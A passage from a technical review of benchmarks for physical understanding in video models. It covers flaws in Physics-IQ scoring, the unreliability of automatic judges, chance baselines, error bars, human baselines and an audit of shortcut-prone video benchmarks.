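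People's judgements partly support the benchmark. When five doctoral students compared real clips with generated ones, they found the generated clip more plausible in only 3 of 200 comparisons. They also preferred VideoPoet's videos to Sora's by 19 to 6, but they favoured the lower-scoring model in one of the four match-ups.

### What a still video would score

Physics-IQ treats two frames without movement as a perfect match, so a completely still video gets full marks for spatiotemporal overlap in every frame where the real scene is also still. If nothing moves in 30% of the real frames, the still video scores 0.30 on this overlap and, in any scene with movement, 0 on the other two. Its total is ⅓ × 0.30 / 0.535, or about 19%, minus a small penalty for pixel error. Three of the eight models in the original study scored lower than that. The true share of still frames may differ, but the example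 shows that a video can earn points without predicting anything.

A nearly still video can do better. If it shows a little movement in the right place and then stops, it gets some credit on the other overlaps and keeps most of the credit for the still frames.

Li and Wang work out when stillness pays. Let *p* be the probability that the real scene is moving in a given frame, and *J* the overlap a model can expect if it shows movement and the scene does move. Staying still scores 1 − *p* on average, and moving scores *pJ*. Staying still is at least as good when

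*p* ≤ 1 / (1 + *J*)

With *J* = 0.3, a model should show movement only if it assigns a probability *p* of at least 0.77 to something moving. At *p* = 0.7, a still frame scores 0.30 on average and a moving one 0.21.

Pixel error creates a similar incentive to blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to end up one metre to the left or one metre to the right. A faithful generator produces each outcome half the time. Another always puts the ball in the middle, where it never goes. Lower numbers are better in this table:

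| Where the generator puts the ball | Average squared distance from the recording | Average distance, minus half the average gap between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, equally often | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 2 | 1 |
| Always in the middle | 1 | 1 |

Squared distance gives the best score to the middle position, which is impossible, and scores the faithful generator no better than one that ignores half of what can happen. The measure in the last column corrects this by comparing two videos generated from the same starting frame and giving credit for the difference between them. Li and Wang's version of Physics-IQ works this way.

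They tested it on an odd result. Diffusion models usually remove noise in dozens of steps, and cutting this to two makes their videos blurry, but the official scores barely reflected the damage. In one scene, the real ball rolled for up to 2.9 seconds, but in Wan 2.2's two-step videos it smeared and stopped within 1.75 seconds. In the table, higher scores are better, and the usual number of steps is 35 for Cosmos3-Nano and 50 for the other models.

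| Model | Official score, usual steps | Official score, two steps | Two-sample score, usual steps | Two-sample score, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 30.1 | 35.6 | 73.7 | 60.7 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.4 | 30.1 | 72.5 | 60.9 |
| Wan 2.1 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 76.6 | 62.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 69.8 | 65.2 |

The official score clearly rose for CogVideoX and did not clearly fall for any of the other four models. The two-sample score fell for all five. This is strong evidence that small gains on Physics-IQ can come from blur and stillness.

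The new scores are easy to misread, though. Tiny specks of movement in random places would get about 69.5 on the motion part, so a score of 74 doesn't mean a model is three-quarters of the way to perfect physics. A second real take, scored as if it were the only possible outcome, gets 58.9, which is lower than every generator's score. The two-sample score measures whether a model produces the right range of outcomes, not whether a particular video is physically correct.

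### A corrected benchmark and the scores of 2026

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the original clips and prompts. Of the 198 test items, 69 had unclear or incorrect prompts. One described a paintbrush rotating on a rotating platform, but the platform stays still. In 59 items, something unrelated to the experiment moved, such as the tool that released a falling object, so a model could lose points for failing to predict that movement.

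The team rewrote the prompts and froze the irrelevant parts of the reference videos. They also changed the score so that every clip counts equally. For each clip, they divide each overlap by its two-take value and the two-take pixel error by the model's pixel error, then cap all four results at 1 and average them.

| Model | Original benchmark | Verified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
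| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third. It lost the most when the team removed the irrelevant movement, so part of its lead had probably come from matching that movement.

Sora 2's results show how much a score can depend on things other than physics. Better prompts alone doubled its score on the original benchmark, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. A single run with the original prompts had scored 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after the model's release, but the score with those prompts was only 12.7 the following April. Rädsch and colleagues checked that the low score was not caused by a mistake in their set-up, but they can't see what changed behind OpenAI's interface, so scores for closed models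 need to be reported with the date of the test.

MiniMax-H3 has the highest score of the newer generators on the verified benchmark, 40.59, reported by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *SPAR*. They also generated three MiniMax-H3 videos for each scene and used V-JEPA 2's surprise score to help choose the best. The result rose to 44.47 when they subtracted the surprise for still versions of the same video, so that a video would not win just because its scenery was easy to predict. On the original benchmark, *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 62.0% for the generator MAGI-1, also with help from a surprise score. MAGI-1 received several starting frames, which show how fast things are already moving, so its result isn't comparable with those of models that start from one picture.

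Scores have risen considerably since 2024. It is unclear how much of the rise reflects better physics, because the verified benchmark still compares each video with a single recording. Freezing the reference after an experiment ends also adds still frames, which fairly credit a model that correctly shows everything coming to rest but give the same credit to one that stops the motion too early.

### Ratings without a recording

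Raters who judge a video on its own can accept any plausible outcome. VideoPhy-2, which Hritik Bansal, Clark Peng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses prompts that describe actions. People give each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it follows the prompt and one for physical common sense. The main result, called joint performance, is the share of videos that get at least 4 on both. In the first human ratings, from 2025, the best model reached only about 22% on the hard subset of prompts.

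The SPAR team reports higher scores for newer generators on the 180 hard prompts: 53.33% for HunyuanVideo-1.5 and 59.81% for MiniMax-H3. But GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated those videos, so the gap between 22% and 59.81% could come from the change of judge as well as from better generators.

Joint performance is also a weaker measure of physics than it seems. A small version of Wan 2.2 got at least 4 for physical common sense on 73.33% of its videos, but at least 4 for following the prompt on only 35.56%. Its joint score was 27.22%. Most of the videos that failed the joint test didn't show what the prompt asked for. Leaving out a difficult action can even lower a video's prompt rating while raising its physics rating, because the video has fewer chances to get the physics wrong. Reporting the two ratings separately would make the benchmark more informative.

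### How often automatic judges miss errors

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a video-language model as the judge. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), for example, automatically generates questions about what a video should show and has a model answer them. Sora 2 scored 0.69 on the physics questions and 0.95 on questions about whether the right objects were present. Google's Veo 3 scored 0.68 and 0.98. The reliability of such scores depends on how well the judge notices errors.

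Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of that ability, *Physion-Eval*. They gave five generators the first frames and captions of 2,486 real clips of physical processes and kitchen work, and the generators made 12,718 videos. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees looked for physical glitches. Two checked each video independently, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of videos with at least one glitch.

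| Generator | Third-person view | First-person view |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8 | 96.4 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| Average | 83.3 | 93.5 |

The same family of models can look excellent when evaluators are asked a different question. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on its own generators, people checked each video against a list of yes-or-no points covering general quality as well as physics. Veo 3.1 scored 91.3 on videos made from text. Both results can be right, because a video can pass nine checks out of ten and still contain a glitch.

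To test the judges, the Physion-Eval team selected generated videos with clear glitches and mixed them with an equal number of real clips. Sixteen untrained viewers and ten AI models then said whether each clip looked physically realistic. The measure was

*J* = share of real clips judged realistic − share of generated clips judged realistic

A judge that accepts 90% of real clips and 60% of generated ones scores 30%, and one that accepts everything scores 0%. In the third-person videos, people scored between 24.9% and 37.1%, depending on the generator, and the best AI judge result was 19.1%. In the first-person videos, people scored between 48.4% and 61.8%, and the best AI result was 9.8%. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted 74.4% of the third-person videos with glitches and 90.1% of the first-person ones.

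The AI judges' main fault was that they accepted nearly every video. Giving them more frames barely helped and sometimes hurt, and letting them reason for longer didn't help either. When they did reject a video, the reason could be wrong. In one video, a piece of melting ice sprays water without a cause and then grows, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cited a shadow that wasn't there.

These judges date from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol may do better, but Physion-Eval did not test them, and greater general capability does not guarantee accurate ratings.

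### When a judge detects generation instead of physics

A judge that knew nothing about physics could get a perfect score on Physion-Eval's *J* by recognising the smooth skin, odd textures or drifting details of AI video, because every generated clip in the test had a glitch and no real clip did. Zhang and colleagues stress that detecting fakes is a different task, since a generated video can be physically correct and a real one can look impossible when played backwards. But their test contains neither kind of clip, so it can't separate the two abilities. The same problem affects the human scores, since some viewers may have rejected a video because it looked generated and only then found a physical reason.

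This makes the gap between people and AI judges harder to interpret. But the AI judges still accepted most of the faulty videos, so they were not using either kind of clue well.

The expert glitch rates may also be too high. One of the most common categories, "temporal coherence breakdown", covers abrupt changes in an object's texture or fine detail. These changes break the expectation that objects keep their appearance, but they are also a typical rendering fault of AI video. The experts annotated only generated videos, so it is unknown how often they would have found a "glitch" in real footage. The true rate of physical errors is probably high, but lower than 83%.

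A fairer test would add physically correct generated videos and real videos edited to be impossible. Simulation is another solution, because a designer can render the possible and impossible clips in the same way. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U* has 600 such pairs, plus 100 clips in which an object passes behind something and reappears normally. In the impossible clips, an object appears, vanishes, changes shape, passes through something, defies gravity or starts moving without a cause.

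The judge answers a yes-or-no question about each of the six kinds of violation. At most one is present, so a judge that always said "no" would be right on about 92% of the questions. Reka therefore uses the F1 score:

*F*1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A judge that always answers "no" scores 0. For the main score, a hit counts only if the judge also names the right object and the right frames, so a lucky guess is unlikely to count. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 60.1%, and the lowest score was about 14%.

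Some of the errors start before the model reasons about physics. Reka put a random number on each frame of a 120-frame video and asked the models to read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them and Qwen3.5-plus recovered none, although both read every number when they received the frames as separate pictures. When the numbers were consecutive, Gemini gave every number correctly from the video too, apparently by filling in the ones it had skipped. A judge that skips frames can easily miss an object that abruptly changes position from one frame to the next.

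When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, judges also tended to say it had left the scene, even if it had been standing still.

Writing out each object's position in every frame improved the models' scores considerably. On the task about objects that start moving without a cause, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose by 141%. Reka concludes that the models understand the physics but can't extract the facts from the video. The claim about extracting facts is well supported, but the claim that the models understand the physics is less certain, because a list of positions turns the task into spotting a sudden change in a column of numbers, which takes little understanding of physics.

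### Asking the generator which clip is more likely

*LikePhys* avoids both the judge and the generated video. Its authors rendered valid and invalid versions of 12 kinds of scene, including colliding balls, waving cloth, running taps and moving shadows. They then measured how well a diffusion model could denoise each clip:

1. Add random noise to a valid clip and the same noise to a matched invalid one.
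2. Have the model predict the noise in each clip.
3. Repeat at ten noise levels and average the prediction errors.
4. Count a mistake if the error on the valid clip is as high as on the invalid one, or higher.

Diffusion models learn by predicting noise, and a lower prediction error roughly means that the model assigns the clip a higher likelihood. The plausibility preference error is the share of pairs with a mistake. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

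The best of the 12 models, an earlier HunyuanVideo, had an average error of 43.6%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results for particular kinds of event were sometimes far above or below 50%. The larger Wan 2.1 made mistakes on 13.3% of the pendulum pairs and 64.0% of the river pairs. CogVideoX-5B preferred the invalid clip in 83.3% of the pairs in which an object hits a pyramid of blocks, which is too often to be explained by guessing. The paper suggests that some impossible events may be visually simpler, and therefore easier to denoise. If so, the measure has the same weakness as surprise scores, because it partly reflects how predictable the picture is.

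People rated the physics of videos generated by the same 12 models, so that the measure could be compared with human judgement. About 72% of model pairs were in the same order in the measure's ranking and the human ranking. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.44, where tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

| Ranking method | Agreement with people (tau) |
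|---|---|
| *LikePhys* | 0.44 |
| VideoPhy's automatic judge | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 0.33 |
| VideoPhy-2's automatic judge | −0.09 |

The measure does track human preference, but only moderately. Its lead over VideoPhy's judge is tiny, since 12 models make only 66 pairs and a difference of 0.05 corresponds to about two of them. Agreement varied by scene, from 0.56 for the block pyramid to −0.09 for falling droplets. The measure barely correlated with how attractive the generated videos were, which suggests that it isn't just measuring visual quality.

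LikePhys can show that a generator assigns a higher likelihood to a physically valid clip than to an invalid one, but not that it would produce a valid clip. It also requires access to the model's noise predictions, so outsiders can't use it on closed generators such as Veo. Readouts from a generator's internal layers require similar access.

### Beyond the training range

In 2024, Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether video generators learn physical laws or imitate their training examples. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, they trained diffusion models from scratch on simple simulated videos of moving and colliding shapes, so that they could control exactly what the training data contained. Within the training range of speeds and sizes, predictions became almost perfect with more data and larger models. Outside that range, errors stayed much higher, and making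 the models larger did not fix them. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar objects fell in between, and it improved as the training data covered more combinations.

The models' errors looked like imitation of their training examples. When an object had an unfamiliar speed, its speed in the generated video tended to drift towards one the model had trained on. When features conflicted, the models matched training examples by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape, so a ball could turn into a square because the training squares had been the same colour.

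This was good evidence about small models trained on a narrow set of simulations, but weaker evidence about commercial generators, whose training videos cover far more situations. It is also now two years old.

LikePhys, a later paper, reports that error generally falls as models get larger, train on more data and process more frames. The larger Wan 2.1 model had an error of 43.8%, compared with 48.0% for the smaller one. But CogVideoX-5B did slightly worse than the 2B version, with an error of 49.8% compared with 48.2%. All these models trained on different data, so the differences in error may not be due to size.

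Other results from 2026 are more consistent with imitation. In *The Flip Test*, where a small change to the starting frame should reverse the outcome, generators usually produced the same outcome both times, as expected from a model that reproduces the most familiar continuation. But neither test repeats the 2024 experiment, because it is unclear which speeds, objects and events a commercial generator has trained on. A model that succeeds on Physics-IQ's dominoes with a rubber duck may have inferred the duck's effect, or its training data may have included enough interrupted domino runs.

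## Setting chance levels, human baselines and margins of error

A model that picks the impossible clip in 57% of pairs scores seven percentage points above random guessing. To judge whether that difference is meaningful, researchers need to know what a model that has learned nothing would score on the same clips, and how much the result could vary by chance.

### What an untrained network scores

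Guessing between two clips gives 50%, but the 20 untrained networks that Garrido and colleagues tested averaged 58.4% on GRASP's support test. Their scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so one network could easily have scored 48% and another 69%.

Even when a network's settings are random, its prediction error depends on things like how bright the picture is or how much of it changes. Suppose a box falls out of view in most of the possible clips and stays in view in most of the impossible ones. A network will get most pairs right if its error happens to rise when more of the picture is filled, and most wrong if its error happens to fall. Wide variation between random starts is therefore a sign of a low-level difference between the clips, even when the average is near 50%. For comparison, if the support test has about 200 pairs, a tenth of GRASP's total, guessing alone would give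 a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points.

Garrido and colleagues point out that GRASP was designed for models to judge one clip at a time, and that untrained networks could exploit spurious features when the clips were compared in pairs. On IntPhys, where the clips match much more closely, the untrained networks averaged between 51% and 52%, with a standard deviation of about one point.

Some of the excess over 50% on GRASP may be luck. The team used whichever of five context lengths scored best on each property, apparently for the untrained networks too. With 200 pairs, the best of five independent random guessers would average about 54%. This is close to the untrained networks' scores on GRASP's permanence, continuity, gravity and inertia tests, but too low to explain their score on the support test.

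The simplest correction is to subtract the average score of untrained models. V-JEPA's 98.1% on support then becomes a lead of 39.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 46, instead of a lead of 48.1 points over 50% chance. On continuity its lead is 10 points, with an interval of about 2 to 18. Subtraction also removes some of the effect of luck in choosing a context length, as long as the trained and untrained models had the same options.

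Another option is to rescale the score:

Corrected score = (score − floor) / (100 − floor)

This gives 95% for support and 22% for continuity. These are estimates of the share of pairs a model can solve, assuming it does no better than an untrained network on the rest.

Neither correction removes a shortcut completely. Training might teach a network to use the same low-level difference far more reliably than an untrained network does, so the untrained network's score can show that a shortcut exists but not the most a trained model could gain from it.

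A single untrained network may not be enough for a baseline. Xu and Cai used their own model before training, which scored about 50% on IntPhys, compared with the mid-50s after training. One network is probably enough on IntPhys, where scores vary little between untrained networks, but on GRASP's support test a single network's score could easily be ten points off.

### The best of many runs

Bordes and colleagues ran most models on IntPhys 2 about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run separately for nearly every column of their results. Picking the best run will make even a model that guesses look better than chance.

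The easy level shows how much. GPT-4o scored 57.69% there, which is 60 of 104 clips. For *n* independent guesses, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by luck, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

For random guessing on 104 clips, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points around a mean of 50%. The best of twelve independent guessers would score, on average, 1.63 standard errors above that mean, or about 58%, which is slightly more than GPT-4o scored.

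| | Items | Standard error at chance | Average for the best of 12 guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy level, language models | 104 clips | 4.9 | 58.0 |
| Main set, language models | 1,012 clips | 1.6 | 52.6 |
| Main set, predictive models | 506 pairs | 2.2 | 53.6 |

V-JEPA's 53.75% on the main set is also about what the best of twelve guessers would get. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 64.42% on the easy level is more impressive, because the best of twelve guessers would do that well only about one time in 40. But the comparison includes four language models, and if each model's score were the best of twelve guessers' scores, the chance of at least one being that high would be about one in ten.

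These figures illustrate the high end of the effect, because they treat runs of one model as independent, which they are not. The runs of a language model differed only in the prompt and the number of frames, and if all twelve had given the same answers, picking the best would not have raised the score. The assumption of independence can be badly wrong, as it is for the predictive model VideoMAEv2. Its best score on the easy level was 46.00%, or 23 of 50 pairs, and twelve independent guessers would almost never all score that low.

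The held-out score doesn't have this problem because Bordes and colleagues ran each model on the held-out set only once, with the settings that had worked best on the main set. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 193 of 344 clips right, 2.3 standard errors above chance. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right, 1.7 standard errors above chance. Both scored about 56%, but V-JEPA 2's result is weaker evidence because it comes from half as many choices.

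Later tests suggest V-JEPA 2's 57.51% on the main set was high. Su and colleagues measured 52%, even though they also picked the best context length for each condition. The HERA team's starting point was 52.57%. The difference could come from the range of settings each team tried or from the version of the model.

The usual remedy is to choose the settings on separate clips. Garrido and colleagues decided against this because scenes that test the same property are so alike that the separate clips would leak information about the test. Another remedy is to use one setting throughout. *Time-JEPA* used a single context for all of GRASP's properties and found that the original V-JEPA 2.1 got 50.7% of 2,048 pairs right, while the first V-JEPA had scored 66% with a context chosen for each property. The choice of context probably explains only part of the gap, because these are different models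 and fixing the context lowered the first V-JEPA's score only slightly in Garrido and colleagues' check.

### Scenes as the unit of evidence

The standard errors above treat every clip or pair as independent. But the four clips of an IntPhys 2 scene share a setting, objects and lighting, so a model that fails to track a small grey ball in one clip will probably fail to track it in the others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for questions that come in groups. When all groups have *k* items, it reduces to

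Grouped standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between right answers within a group. In reading tests with several questions about one passage, ρ is positive, and Miller found a grouped error as much as three times the ordinary one.

In matched sets, ρ can also be negative. A model that calls every clip possible gets two of the four right in every scene. For this model, ρ is −1/3 and the grouped standard error is zero, because any selection of scenes would give 50% accuracy. The same is true of a surprise score that depends only on an object's path.

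So ignoring the groups can make an interval too narrow or too wide, and it's hard to tell in advance which. The readout study by Hristov and colleagues avoids the problem by resampling whole scenes:

1. Draw 57 scenes at random from the 57 in the test, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the clips of each drawn scene together and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

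For the 228 unaltered clips, the V-JEPA 2 readout scored 54.8%, with an interval from 51.3% to 58.8%. Treating the clips as independent would give about 48% to 61%, which includes chance, so keeping the scenes together made the evidence stronger here. The interval doesn't include variation from training the readout, because the team didn't retrain it for each draw.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice of group depends on how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment, so scenes are not always the right group. Resampling scenes shows how a score might change with new scenes of the same kinds. But the permanence, continuity, and shape and colour tests in IntPhys 2 reuse the same eight tasks, such as the turning cup. To support a claim about new kinds of task, researchers would have to resample tasks,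 and eight is a very small sample.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that both ordinary and grouped intervals are too narrow for small datasets. They recommend Bayesian intervals for grouped data, and either Bayesian or Wilson intervals for independent items. The ordinary formula fails most visibly when scores are near 0% or 100%. For example, people got all 104 of the fixed-camera permanence clips in IntPhys 2 right, so the ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from about 96% to 100%.

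To compare two models on the same clips, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each item. The add-on in the HERA study produced a net gain of nine pairs out of 506. If it fixed nine pairs and broke none, that is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. If it fixed 34 and broke 25, the standard error of the net gain is about √59 ≈ 7.7 pairs, and a gain of nine could easily be luck. Papers should report both the number of pairs fixed and the number broken.

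### How IntPhys 2 measured people

The human score of 96.44% on the main set also depends on how Bordes and colleagues collected and combined the ratings. Hired annotators first watched ten clips and learned that everything in them behaved plausibly. They then rated up to 96 clips each, in random order, from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each clip, and their majority judgment counted as the human answer.

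Bordes and colleagues gave the video-language models no example clips because they judged that the models could not process ten videos at once. Instead, they used prompts to explain that the clip came from a simulator and to tell the models to ignore its visual quality. The models answered yes or no, or 1 or 0, and their best run counted.

Majority voting removes many individual slips. If each rater is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

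3*p*² − 2*p*³

A majority vote of three people who are each right 83% of the time would be right 92% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. That is about the human score on the held-out set. If everyone gets the same difficult clips wrong, voting helps much less and a typical person is closer to 92%. The published figure therefore describes a small panel, and one person alone might do noticeably worse. Voting over three runs would lift a model from 56% to only 59%, even if its runs made unrelated mistakes.

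The best-run rule favours the models instead. Bordes and colleagues adopted it to make up for the models' limited memory. It also scores a model on the prompt that suits it, which matters because Qwen-VL 2.5 couldn't follow the instruction to answer with a digit. But unlike a vote, picking the best run lets lucky runs raise the score. Scoring humans and models by the same rule would make the gap between them easier to interpret, though at nearly 40 points, it is too large for any choice of rule to close.

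The ten practice clips probably raised the human score by showing people how clouds, shadows and movement normally look in the simulator. Without them, someone might mark a stiffly rolling ball as implausible. They helped much less than Physion's practice clips, which came with feedback.

Each annotator also saw all four clips of a scene. Someone who had watched a ball bounce off a brick might more easily notice when the same ball later passed through the brick. A video-language model that judges each clip alone cannot make this comparison.

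The limit of 96 clips, about 16 minutes of video, was meant to prevent fatigue. This brings the score closer to what people can do when they pay attention, which is the right comparison for a test of physical knowledge. Someone deciding whether a model could replace an inspector who gets tired would need a human score that includes the effects of fatigue.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for stating the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between their test and the models'. Video benchmarks would benefit from reporting the same details.

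### Human error and the meaning of a perfect score

On the original IntPhys, people made many more mistakes than V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues compared the model with earlier ratings by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The table gives percent error rates on pairs of videos, with V-JEPA scored by its average surprise.

| | People, event in view | People, event hidden | People, all | V-JEPA, all |
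|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| Unchanging shape | 13 | 16 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Continuity | 20 | 40 | 30.0 | 0.1 |

Adults probably scored lower than V-JEPA on whether objects can jump from place to place because they missed the event or found the scene confusing, not because they know less about how objects behave. V-JEPA may have processed the whole picture more reliably, but it may also have responded to rendering noise too faint for people to see. A score far above the human one is therefore a reason to check the clips for shortcuts.

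On IntPhys 2, people scored lowest (90.44%) when an object changed shape or colour while the camera was moving. They surely know that a suitcase doesn't change colour by itself, so they probably missed the change or forgot what the object looked like before. The benchmark can't distinguish these failures of attention or memory from a lack of physical knowledge, in either people or models.

The majority disagreed with the simulator's label on 26 of the 344 held-out clips. If the clips are independent, the Wilson interval for the human score is about 89% to 95%, so a model that scored 91% would be hard to distinguish from people. A model that scored 100% would match the label on all 26, perhaps by remembering small details better than people or by using a cue unrelated to physics. Someone would have to look at those clips to find out whether people missed a visible violation or the clips are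 unclear.

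## Auditing a finished benchmark for shortcuts

To check a finished benchmark for shortcuts, researchers withhold part of each item, such as the video or the order of its frames, and measure how much of the full score a model can still get.

### From single frames to five kinds of attack

According to *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Shyamal Buch and colleagues showed in 2022 that one selected frame was enough to answer many questions in the video benchmarks of the time. In 2023, Jie Lei and colleagues found that a model using single frames could beat models using several on popular video-and-language datasets. Later audits found that models could keep much of their score on tests of temporal order even when the frames were shuffled.

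Most of these checks covered one or two shortcuts on a few benchmarks. In October 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit of 115 benchmarks, all multiple-choice tests in English that don't require sound. They sampled up to 300 questions from each and tested them with "attackers", which are models or programs that answer with only part of the information. They gave the attackers more information at each step.

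| Step | What the attacker receives | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Options | The answer options alone | The right option stands out from the wrong ones |
| 2. Text | The question as well | Hints in the wording or general knowledge give the answer |
| 3. Other items | Other test questions with their answers | Answers repeat or follow a pattern |
| 4. Frame | One frame, or captions of separate frames | A still picture or a written description is enough |
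| 5. Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | The order of events, or most of the video, may be unnecessary |

Testing a model with the answer options alone before adding a single frame helps locate the shortcut. If the options alone give away the answers, a high score with a single frame doesn't show whether the frame gives them away too.

### How the attackers answer

One attacker at the first step always picks the most common answer position. Another, Claude Opus 5, reads the options. On ExAct, a benchmark about judging people's skill at physical activities, Claude chose the right answer from five options on 240 of 300 questions. In a question about a basketball shot, the right option was the only one that used "participant" instead of "player" and the only one that gave no reason for its advice.

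With the question added, Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer separately, and the higher score counts. On VAU-Bench, a test about anomalies in video, that score was 96% without any frames and 94% with 32 frames.

A model can score well without seeing the video because it knows what usually happens to a dropped glass. That knowledge is part of physical common sense, so a high blind score doesn't necessarily mean that the questions are badly written. But it doesn't show that the model could follow a particular glass in a video either. Whether a blind answer counts as a shortcut depends on whether the benchmark claims to test physical common sense or the ability to follow events in a video.

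At the third step, one attacker copies the answer to the most similar earlier question, and another gives a language model the eight most similar questions with their answers. A third uses an idea from Ellis Brown and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that designers should "train on the test set" to find patterns that don't depend on the video. In the version that Song and colleagues used, the procedure is:

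1. Split the test questions into five groups.
2. Train a simple text-only predictor on the questions and answers in four of them.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth.
4. Repeat with a different group left out each time, until it has answered every question.

The predictor never trains on the answer it has to predict, so a score clearly above chance means that the answers follow a pattern. Suppose a ball reaches the basket in 80% of the questions that mention a blue ramp. The ordinary blind test would miss this pattern because its language model reads one question at a time. The predictor would find it, and so might any model that trains on similar questions. Brown and colleagues used this method to remove predictable items from four test sets.

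The fourth step gives Gemini the video's middle frame and gives Claude short captions of 32 frames. Another model writes each caption without seeing the question or the other frames. One question from the NExT-QA benchmark asks why a blade stopped moving, and the options are a baby, a lady, a girl, a man or a flat battery. The captions describe a man with a drone and none of the other people, so Claude correctly picked the man, although no caption describes him stopping the blade.

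Captions can also carry real evidence of an event, because Claude reads them in order. From "a ball beside a screen", "a screen" and "an empty table", a reader could work out that the ball has vanished. This inference requires some grasp of object permanence, so success with captions may show only that the model doesn't need to process the pixels itself.

In the last step, Gemini and Qwen3-VL-8B receive either 32 frames in random order or 32 frames from one tenth of the video. If a model scores as well with shuffled frames as with ordered ones, the questions may not depend on the order of events, or the model may have put the frames back in order. Sorting five pictures of a ball on a slope is fairly easy, and deciding that the ball rolled down and not up takes some knowledge of physics. The shuffled score is consistent with both explanations.

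### When a benchmark breaks

Song and colleagues define a benchmark's exploitability as the best attacker's lead over guessing:

ε = max(attacker accuracy) − *c*

where *c* is chance accuracy. Each step keeps the attackers from the earlier ones, so ε can only stay the same or rise. A benchmark breaks at the first step where

ε ≥ *s*\* − *c* − δ

Here *s*\* is the accuracy of a reference model with the full video, usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. The tolerance δ is five percentage points, roughly the margin of error for 300 questions. Since *c* is on both sides, it cancels, and a benchmark breaks when an attacker's accuracy comes within five points of the reference model's.

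In this invented example, chance is 25% and the reference scores 70%, so a break requires an exploitability of at least 70 − 25 − 5 = 40 points.

| Step | Best score so far | Exploitability | Does it break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options alone | 35% | 10 | No |
| Question and options | 55% | 30 | No |
| Other items | 55% | 30 | No |
| One frame or captions | 60% | 35 | No |
| Shuffled or shortened video | 67% | 42 | Yes |

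The benchmark resists the blind attack but fails the one based on order. Resisting an attack is a weak guarantee, because the blind reader here still gets 30 of the 45 points between chance and the full score. Two-thirds of the reference model's lead over guessing is therefore available without the video. Designers should publish the exploitability at every step, not just the step where the benchmark broke.

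The same numbers can help interpret a new model's score. If it scores 75%, its lead over the strongest attacker is 75 − 25 − 42 = 8 points. This lead may understate the model's ability, because the model may also have used the video properly on questions that an attacker could answer without it.

### Results for 115 benchmarks

| First step that broke the benchmark | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
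| Options alone | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other items | 5 |
| One frame or captions | 27 |
| Shuffled or shortened video | 15 |
| None | 38 |

An attacker broke 35 benchmarks before receiving a single frame, and 38 resisted every test. A single frame was much less useful than captions. Among the 78 benchmarks with complete results at that step, the attacker came within five points of the reference on 8 using one frame and on 23 using captions.

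On the 51 benchmarks with both order tests at the last step, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they received only a tenth of the video. The 96% figure understates the harm from shuffling, because part of any score comes from guessing. On a two-option test, a model that drops from 60% to 57.6% keeps 96% of its accuracy but loses about a quarter of its lead over chance. Shuffling also hurt accuracy much more on some benchmarks. Models kept only 48% of their accuracy on TVBench, which was designed to test temporal order, and 54% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning.

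The number of benchmarks that survive depends heavily on the tolerance, δ. With δ at three points, 45 resist every attack, but at eight points only 19 do. Song and colleagues also recounted using only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark claims to test. They ignored blind readers for tests of reasoning and knowledge, and shuffling and shortening for tests that don't mainly concern time. By this count, 53 benchmarks survived, while 29 still broke before any frame was shown.

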